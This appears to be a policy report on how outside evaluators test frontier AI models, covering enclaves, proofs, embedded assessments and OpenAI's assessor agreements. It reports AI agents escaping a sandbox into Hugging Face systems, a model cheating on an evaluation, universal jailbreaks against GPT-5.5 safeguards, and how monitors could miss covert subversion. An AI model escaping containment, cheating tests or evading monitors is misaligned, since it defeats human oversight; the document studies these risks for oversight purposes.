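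| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of excluded sites and topics, and of dual-use topics kept in | What the developer says it tried to remove | Whether the filter worked |
| The share of dual-use text, and an estimate of how much got past the filters | Roughly how much relevant material the model saw | How accurate the estimates are, and whether the data contains a small planted set |
| Controlled searches of the dataset | Whether particular phrases or subjects appear | Anything the evaluator didn't think to search for |
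| Scores from a scan that the developer runs with the evaluator's instructions | How often an automated reader finds signs of a problem | Whether the reader missed cases or misread them |
| Data from between two checkpoints that behave differently | What may have caused that change | The rest of the training run |
| Records from an old training run | Whether the inspection method works | Anything about the current model |

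Summaries take little effort to provide and mostly help the evaluator decide what to test. The evaluator can learn more from proportions, but small percentages can be misleading. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, 2 per cent of the original data was dual-use biology, and its filter missed 1 per cent of that. The model would still have been trained on about 2 billion tokens of the material, more than six times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest fine-tuning attack. A planted set like the one in the poisoning study would be far too small to affect any reported proportion.

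Controlled searches seem the best compromise for most claims about training data. An evaluator can use them to check for test questions, banned sources and known triggers, and the developer can return counts or short extracts instead of whole documents. But the developer has to allow follow-up searches, because the evaluator will often learn from the first results that they used the wrong terms.

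Scans have a similar problem. Apollo Research expects evaluators to need some raw data to improve their instructions, and suggests that the developer return only the highest-scoring examples or those on which different scanning models disagree. These would reveal false alarms and some borderline cases, but not a deceptive transcript that every scanning model scored low, so the evaluator should also see a small random sample.

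Every arrangement in the table also relies on the developer to provide the real records. The developer could search an incomplete copy of the data or leave an embarrassing decision out of the log, by mistake or on purpose. An evaluator with two neighbouring checkpoints and the data between them could ask the developer to repeat that stretch of training under observation, starting from the first checkpoint, and see whether the result closely matches the second. This would be expensive for a long stretch but feasible for a few short ones chosen at random. Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify the records without revealing the data, though Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for computations this large.

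## Letting evaluators use weights without giving them a copy

Structured access lets an outsider run specific operations on a model without receiving its weights. A developer can provide it through a remote interface, at its own offices, or in a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides a computation from the people who run the machine. The developer can also run the test alone and supply a mathematical proof of the score.

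| Arrangement | What the evaluator sends | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator must trust | What the developer must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote interface | Prompts, probes, steering directions | Replies, scores, selected activations | That the developer ran the right model and kept no copy of the tests | That the evaluator will protect the results |
| Developer's premises | Tests, loaded onto the developer's machines | A view of the internals, and results cleared for removal | The same | The people it lets in |
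| Secure enclave | Encrypted tests and code | Results that both sides agreed to release | The chip makers, the cloud company and the approved software | The same |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Tests, in the proposals so far | A score and a proof | The proof system | The proof system |

### Remote interfaces and visits

Developers already serve their models through interfaces, so they only have to add operations to them. The evaluator might send a prompt and a layer number and get back that layer's activations, or send a steering direction and a strength and get back the altered reply. An evaluator can use steering to suppress refusals as well as test awareness, so a developer should probably offer it only to people it would trust with a helpful-only model.

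A fixed menu of operations suits tests planned in advance better than it suits an investigation, where the evaluator may want to try a new operation after each odd result. One such operation is path patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another along a single route through the network to see whether that route causes a behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell place it among the methods that need more than layer-by-layer access. Under a 2023 proposal for a "flexible query API", the developer would accept the evaluator's own code instead of offering a menu, but would read and approve every line.

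An evaluator who visits the developer can use any method, including gradient search and fine-tuning, on a workstation with no outside connection. The developer's staff can inspect whatever the visitor wants to take away. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible. A visit of a few days also leaves little time to follow up surprising results, though some developers now offer longer placements.

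Both arrangements protect the weights fairly well, but the evaluator's tests end up on the developer's machines.

### The evaluator has secrets too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that earlier proposals protected the developer's secrets but mostly neglected the evaluator's. They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each require something from the other that the other wants to keep private.

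A developer may want to hide activations that the evaluator needs, while the evaluator wants to hide its test questions. The developer also wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to get it is to watch what the evaluator sends, but this would expose the questions, which the developer has no direct need to read.

Evaluators hide their tests mainly because a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another that found contamination inflates the scores of larger models more. Tests for national security work may also contain dangerous information, which is another reason to hide them.

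Knowing how a test will be scored can be enough for a developer to game it. If the evaluator will measure only the share of harmful requests a filter catches, the developer can make the filter block almost everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signals to detect official emissions tests, and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such a detector, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place.

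A developer's offer not to record queries may not be enough. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether such offers covered outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that queries went unrecorded. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not run their fully private set through the company's interface.

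However, secrecy can make an evaluation worse. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of that help by telling evaluators more about the model. An evaluator could also share its method and a few sample questions while keeping the real ones hidden.

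A neutral intermediary could solve the problem without new technology. It would see both the model and the tests, and tell each side only what that side needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and both sides would need to agree on an intermediary they trust.

### How a secure enclave works

An enclave replaces the intermediary with a chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine would see only scrambled data if it read the memory.

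The evaluator also needs to know what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short number derived from the contents of a file. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The chip signs a report listing these hashes, a step called attestation. The report includes a random number that the evaluator has just sent, so the operator can't replay an old report. It also contains a temporary public key, which the evaluator uses to encrypt its tests so that only this enclave can read them.

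An evaluator can use a hash to check the software only if they know what the hash should be. Ideally, the software is public and every build produces an identical file, so the evaluator can build it and compute the expected hash themselves. They can't build the lowest layers this way because that code is closed, but it comes from the chip maker, which both sides have to trust anyway.

Encryption doesn't protect the tests if the approved software copies them out of the enclave, so each side has to check the other's code. But a developer's code for running its model can contain trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* addresses this by letting each side black out parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

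The scheme assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user, and that the chip's secrets stay hidden. Researchers broke earlier enclaves in other ways, such as inducing faults in the hardware or measuring signals that leaked from it.

### One enclave evaluation from start to finish

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps, and details from AVERI's test help fill them in.

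1. The developer gathers its weights and code, and the evaluator gathers its tests. AVERI used prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers. The pilot used a Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 processor.
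3. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the tests to develop it.
5. Each side uploads its private material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves the job.
7. The enclave runs the job and releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them. In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's replies and its staff judged them.

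According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies. Hiding the replies is essential because a reply usually reveals the prompt.

The pilot fell short of its design. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or limit it to the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system's builds, because they require Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports.

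The cloud company, the verifier and the developer were all Google, so AVERI was relying on Google's machines to hide its prompts from Google, and those machines also ran Google code that AVERI couldn't read. This makes the protection for the evaluator weaker than the word "cryptographic" suggests. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and the arrangement still protected them better than an ordinary interface would have. Using a different cloud company would give the evaluator more independence, but the developer would then have to trust that company, perhaps a competitor, with its encrypted weights.

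The pilot is evidence that two organisations can agree on such a test and carry it out. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot provides no evidence about whether Gemini is safe.

### Time, cost and model size

The only detailed timing comes from a smaller 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues). The trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 per cent of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

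The publication on the 2026 pilot gives no running time or price, but it also identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Both publications cite a slowdown of under 5 per cent from using the enclave. This figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and neither pilot measured it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the largest model used in these pilots. Google calls it frontier-class, though it was the lightest model in a generation that Google had already replaced. The pilot's H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model had fewer than 80 billion parameters if all its weights were stored there at one byte each. At that precision, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone, and more for the activations.

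When a model is spread over many processors, they have to encrypt what they send to one another, and the timing of that traffic could reveal how the developer designed the model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that confidential evaluations needed significant efficiency gains before they would be practical for frontier models. The Gemini pilot achieved some of those gains, but not enough to make such evaluations practical.

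More organisations are now working on the problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between the US government's AI testing centre and OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and tests confidential. Irregular and Anthropic have published design principles for serving a model whose weights stay inside this kind of hardware. Developers might build such systems to protect their weights from theft, and evaluators could then use the same systems at little extra cost.

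### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In an evaluation, the developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a hash-like value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the tests and returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

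Random checks make this possible. Most of a model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the table *A*, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), by the table *B*, with rows (1, 4) and (2, 1), gives *C*, with rows (4, 9) and (6, 3). The evaluator picks a random list, such as *r* = (1, 2), and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. Both equal (22, 12), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 9 to a 10, *Cr* would be (24, 12) and the check would fail. For large tables, the check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to committed numbers, so the evaluator never sees *A*.

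The developer bears the expense because it has to produce the proof. As an illustration, if proving a computation cost 1,000 times as much as running it, a test that would normally cost $50 would cost $50,000. Charnock and colleagues warn that cryptographic tools are still too inefficient for very large computations, which applies here too.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss two proposals from 2024, by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. Both assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so an evaluator could safely use its questions only once. The evaluator should also choose the random seed that controls the model's sampling. Otherwise the developer could run the test repeatedly and prove only the most favorable score.

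### Is it the same model that the public uses?

A developer may have a reason to submit one version for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version that does best in a safety test may be less useful to customers. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about the model. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could give two different models the same number.

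A hash of the weights is harder to misuse. The evaluator records it during the test and compares it with the hash of the model on sale. But a developer could compute the hash of one file and load another, so the evaluator also needs attestation from the machines running the model, both during the test and after release. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because developers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer would therefore have to list a hash for every version it serves.

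An evaluator without attestation can compare the tested model's outputs with the public model's. If the tested model answers "yes" to some prompt 30 per cent of the time and the public model does so 35 per cent of the time, the evaluator would need about 1,400 replies from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Comparing log-probabilities takes far fewer queries. The same weights give nearly the same values for the same text each time, so a few passages may be enough to reveal a change.

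Matching outputs can't prove that two models are identical, because a backdoored copy may behave normally on every prompt the evaluator tries. Brundage and colleagues say that fingerprinting techniques may let outsiders detect significant changes to a model's weights, but that researchers need to better understand the limits of these techniques.

### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. The institute received one checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and experts needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but "a configuration issue in the version provided" prevented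 the institute from verifying that the final set worked.

The safeguards mattered because the model was capable enough to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. An expert would need about 20 hours to do it.

A hash of the weights wouldn't have solved this problem, because OpenAI could change GPT-5.5's other safeguards without changing the main model's weights. These safeguards include a fast classifier that picks out cybersecurity content, a slower model that reads this content and blocks high-risk replies, and procedures for restricting suspicious accounts.

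OpenAI reports that other outside testers also attacked the safeguards, and that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. This is useful evidence that the updates fixed known weaknesses, but weaker evidence about attacks not yet found, which the institute could have looked for. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough, while accepting that they might be.

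Developers and evaluators could make such failures less likely with a signed list of everything that affects the model's behaviour: hashes of the weights and classifiers, the thresholds for blocking, the system prompt, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. The evaluator could check the list before starting and compare it with the version on sale afterwards. As a quick test, the evaluator could also try an old jailbreak that the model should now block. If it still works, either the fix has failed or the evaluator has the wrong configuration. Testing the public product after launch can also reveal whether the safeguards work, but too late to influence the release.

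### Which methods fit which arrangement

Both enclave pilots only ran prompts through a model and collected the replies. Enclaves could in principle support work on a model's internals, since they can run any code that both sides approve.

| Method | Remote interface | Developer's premises | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes, in both pilots | Yes, at a high cost |
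| Probes | If the developer returns activations or runs the probe | Yes | Possible | Possible for a fixed probe |
| Steering | If the developer offers it | Yes | Possible | Possible for a fixed direction |
| Fine-tuning | If the developer offers it | Yes | Possible, with more memory | Probably impractical |
| Gradient search | If the developer runs the search | Yes | Possible, with more memory | Probably impractical |
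| Tracing a behaviour through many layers | Only with custom code | Yes | Possible | Probably impractical |

Approvals would slow down exploratory work in an enclave. At the pace of the 2024 trial, preparation and approval for 20 rounds of new code would take about nine hours. The two sides could avoid most of this delay by approving a set of operations in advance, such as reading any layer or adding any steering direction, and letting the evaluator combine them freely.

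For now, working on the developer's premises is the most practical way to investigate a large model in depth, and an enclave is the best way to run a secret benchmark. An evaluator that needs to do both could run its secret questions in an enclave and use less sensitive ones on the developer's machines.

### What still gets out

Even a perfect enclave releases results, and an evaluator's hidden code could use them to smuggle out parts of the weights. Capping the size of the results limits how much can leak, as it does for exported activations. A thousand pass-or-fail results hold at most 1,000 bits, and a thousand written replies of 2,000 bytes each hold up to 16 million bits. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up eight trillion bits.

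A strict cap can keep the evaluator from seeing important evidence. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on recognising that the model had cheated, which scores alone would have hidden. Evaluators need to read at least some of the transcripts.

A size cap protects other secrets less well. A single list of activations reveals the model's width, and response times give clues to its size and design.

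### Logs, deadlines and contracts

Hardware and cryptography don't determine who gets access or what happens to the results. Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for weaponisation and for each of their threat categories except model manipulation. They assign all the technical controls to developers, and nearly all the others to developers and evaluators jointly.

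Some of these controls add very little work for evaluators. Credentials can expire automatically when the evaluation ends, and a checklist can make sure someone closes forgotten accounts. Hardware security keys make stolen passwords much less useful. Hurel and colleagues also recommend assessing an evaluator's security before granting access and screening its staff. Screening takes time, so developers would do better to vet a pool of evaluators in advance than to start a few days before a release.

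Logging is more contentious. Hurel and colleagues recommend that the developer and evaluator log and review sessions, and that the developer check the queries for suspicious patterns. But a developer that reads full logs also sees the evaluator's tests, which brings back the mutual privacy problem. The developer could instead see only the time, size and type of each operation, while the contents stay encrypted unless an independent party opens them in a dispute. This would reveal a bulk download, but it might not reveal that an evaluator, or a thief using the evaluator's login, was asking a helpful-only model for a few dangerous instructions.

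Contracts cover conduct that technology can't prevent. The terms include a ban on collecting data for distillation, a duty to report dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, legal protection for good-faith research, and "IP non-compete clauses". These clauses are reasonable if they only forbid an evaluator to use one developer's secrets in work for another. A clause that stopped evaluators from testing competitors' models would be harmful, because few organisations can do this work and much of their value comes from comparing companies.

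Deletion clauses require the evaluator to destroy the developer's data when the work ends. The developer can't verify that the evaluator has deleted every copy, which is another reason not to hand over weights. Deletion can also destroy evidence, such as original transcripts that someone may need if the model later causes harm or the developer disputes a finding. The two sides could leave an encrypted copy of the transcripts with a third party and agree in advance on who may open it.

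The controls that Hurel and colleagues list mostly protect the developer. None of them expressly forbids the developer to keep the evaluator's tests or train on them. Evaluators should ask for a clause forbidding both whenever they send tests through an ordinary interface, because the developer's promise is then their only protection.

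## Evaluators working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer's offices, usually on its machines, with access to some of its internal systems, documents and staff. The weights and data stay where they are, and the developer controls what the evaluators take away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

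Embedded evaluators can examine the company as well as the model. For instance, they can find out whether a monitoring system covers all the AI agents that employees use and whether anyone reads its alerts. Someone who tests a model through an interface has to rely on what the company says about both.

This arrangement keeps the developer's weights fairly safe but leaves its know-how more exposed. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to come across sensitive information by accident. They suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts.

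### The first engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot was small, but it is the best evidence so far that an embedded outside evaluator can find problems the developer has missed.

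In May, METR published a Frontier Risk Report, a pilot involving four developers. The pilot included a questionnaire, and OpenAI later gave METR updated answers for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Questionnaires are an easy way to ask about a company's procedures, but an evaluator who has only the answers can't see whether staff follow those procedures.

The second embedded assessment followed an incident during internal testing in which OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved, even though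 customers can query a public model. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to test models earlier, but a developer could allow earlier testing remotely. A better reason to embed evaluators is that the incident also depended on OpenAI's containment and monitoring, which an outsider can't test by sending prompts to a model.

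### The September pledges

After the incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support for the idea.

"Employee-like" and "employee-level" access have no obvious meaning, because a new recruit in sales sees less than a senior researcher. Charnock and colleagues propose a useful standard: evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If evaluators ask for something else, the developer should provide it unless it has a specific reason not to, which it should tell them.

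On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, where early publication could help attackers, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, who have an interest in knowing before the fix arrives.

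Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Amodei had committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, whereas the two earlier assessments each had a fixed purpose and lasted weeks or days. In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. Tests of a finished model could not have produced this finding because it concerns how a company works.

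### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. The four organisations it chose have different tasks and different access.

| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI opens | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some researchers | Six people for four months |
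| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internals, which Goodfire studies with its own platform | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints to sample, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

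The details about Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR come from OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it goes. This freedom is valuable because evaluators rarely know at the start where the problems are. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

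Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for anyone who will handle unreleased models, though a developer could also use them to keep out a critic.

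Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes refusals public, so an unreasonable one has some consequences for OpenAI, but Transluce still won't have the missing evidence.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the complete findings. The public therefore won't see the pilot's findings about the kind of model involved in the Hugging Face incident, even though risks from internal use are a main reason for embedding evaluators.

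Goodfire, by contrast, will report its findings first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing the sale suggests some independence, but a company that helps a developer debug its training is still partly assessing its own work.

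### Can any of them compute on the base weights?

OpenAI's access lists for the four assessors include models, checkpoints, transcripts and data. They do not mention the pretrained base model or its weights.

METR's terms are for "sampling" checkpoints, which requires only an interface, not access to the weights. Transluce will be able to read the models' raw reasoning and use some of its own tools on them, which also needn't involve the weights. Apollo Research gets tools and computing power for independent tests. The tests could include probes or steering, but OpenAI's description is too general to tell.

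Goodfire comes closest to having base-weight access. Its researchers study models' internals, and someone has to run computations on the weights to produce the activations they examine. If Goodfire can choose those computations, it has base-weight access in the broad sense that includes versions trained from the base model. Goodfire therefore appears to have the deepest technical access of the assessors, but the smallest role as a public check on OpenAI.

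Without the base model, METR may still be able to see what the reinforcement learning run changed if it can sample the checkpoint the run started from and compare it with later ones. But that starting checkpoint may already have gone through other post-training, so the comparison wouldn't show which behaviours came from pretraining.

Lacking base weights matters more for some of these assessments than for others. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests, so it mostly needs the tests, their results and models to try them on. Apollo Research is investigating where a tendency to subvert oversight might come from, and it would help to have a baseline from before post-training.

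### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research's pilot is the most ambitious of the four. Its six-person team will have about 100 person-weeks if everyone works full-time, compared with three person-weeks in METR's March pilot. It will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert their developer's control.

| Claim | What would refute it | Why finding nothing may not settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
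| Training did not encourage subversion | Training that rewarded a model for evading oversight | The team may not see the part of training responsible |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A clear attempt during a test | The model may recognise the test |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | A clear attempt in OpenAI's records | The monitors may have missed it |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An attempt whose reasoning left no detectable trace | The team may know only about attempts that someone detected |

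All four claims are favourable to OpenAI, and the first three are that something did not happen. One good counterexample would refute any of those three, but confirming one requires broad access. For the third claim, suppose OpenAI's agents attempted subversion in 20 of ten million internal tasks, and the monitors flagged none of the 20. Apollo Research would find none of these attempts by reading everything the monitors had flagged. If it also read 3,000 other tasks chosen at random, it would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing one.

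A clean record of internal use is therefore only as reassuring as the monitoring behind it, so the fourth claim matters most. Clean tests and logs are much stronger evidence if a model planning subversion would almost certainly reveal it in its reasoning, and much weaker if the model could plan without leaving detectable reasoning. The first claim helps less than it seems to, because a model could learn to subvert oversight without being directly rewarded for it.

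Apollo Research will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI's published access list covers the first stage. It includes behaviour that the monitors flagged, but properly assessing the third claim would also require records of ordinary internal use that the monitors did not flag.

### Redactions and attestation

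METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The embedded pilots give evaluators better terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can say how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

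Suppose Apollo Research finds that one set of coding tasks rewarded models for hiding failures. OpenAI might ask Apollo Research to remove the scoring rule and the transcripts, since a rival could learn from them. Apollo Research could still publish the finding and explain that the removed evidence was central to it. Readers would know what Apollo Research had concluded and how much they had to take on trust, but couldn't check the reasoning.

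Transluce also has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. That category is very broad, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so much will depend on how often OpenAI requests redactions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see the unredacted findings, so someone outside the company's management would be able to see if a redaction was misleading.

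A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with them only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Attestation here means a statement from the company confirming the information, not the signed reports that secure enclaves produce.

For example, an engineer might mention that the team ignored a warning during a training run. Apollo Research could check the training records for the warning and, if it was there, publish that finding without OpenAI's confirmation. If the records didn't show whether the engineer was right, Apollo Research would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

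OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting such a rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. The rule also pushes evaluators towards records, which are usually better evidence than memory. But some of the most useful information is never written down, such as why staff chose one fix over another or what they worried about before a release. The company being assessed then decides whether evaluators can use that information.

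The rule may also make employees more cautious. An engineer who tells an evaluator something awkward must expect the evaluator to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. OpenAI could reduce this problem by promising not to try to identify the source and by letting evaluators put several related questions in one request.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

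Employees had a recent reason to be careful. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC reports, states that the three denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter on 8 October. It also reports that OpenAI accused them the next day of a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

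Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Korbak made every effort to follow the company's policies, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Mikita Balesni, a co-founder of Apollo Research, was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

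Jasmine Wang's case was different. The letter says that she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. It also says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

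*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended the firings after the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects the researchers with the Hugging Face investigation, but that doesn't show that OpenAI fired them because of what the investigation found. The researchers say the rules were unclear and OpenAI says they betrayed its trust, so the public statements don't settle whether they broke a clear rule.

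The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it among four assessors the following month. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November terms partly do this by specifying whom assessors may talk to and what they may publish, but they allow much less than the open collaboration Korbak and colleagues wanted to preserve.

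### Does this count as employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research had also said that the terms of its pilot fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Because two of the four assessors describe their own terms this way, it is hard to argue that the November programme fulfils Altman's pledge.

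Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She thinks such interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

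Von Arx also objects that no assessor has access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Slack messages would show how staff reacted to a problem at the time, which can differ from how they describe it months later. But Slack also contains trade secrets and private conversations that have nothing to do with safety. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the sources an evaluator could use. OpenAI could open only the channels about the training run or monitoring system under assessment.

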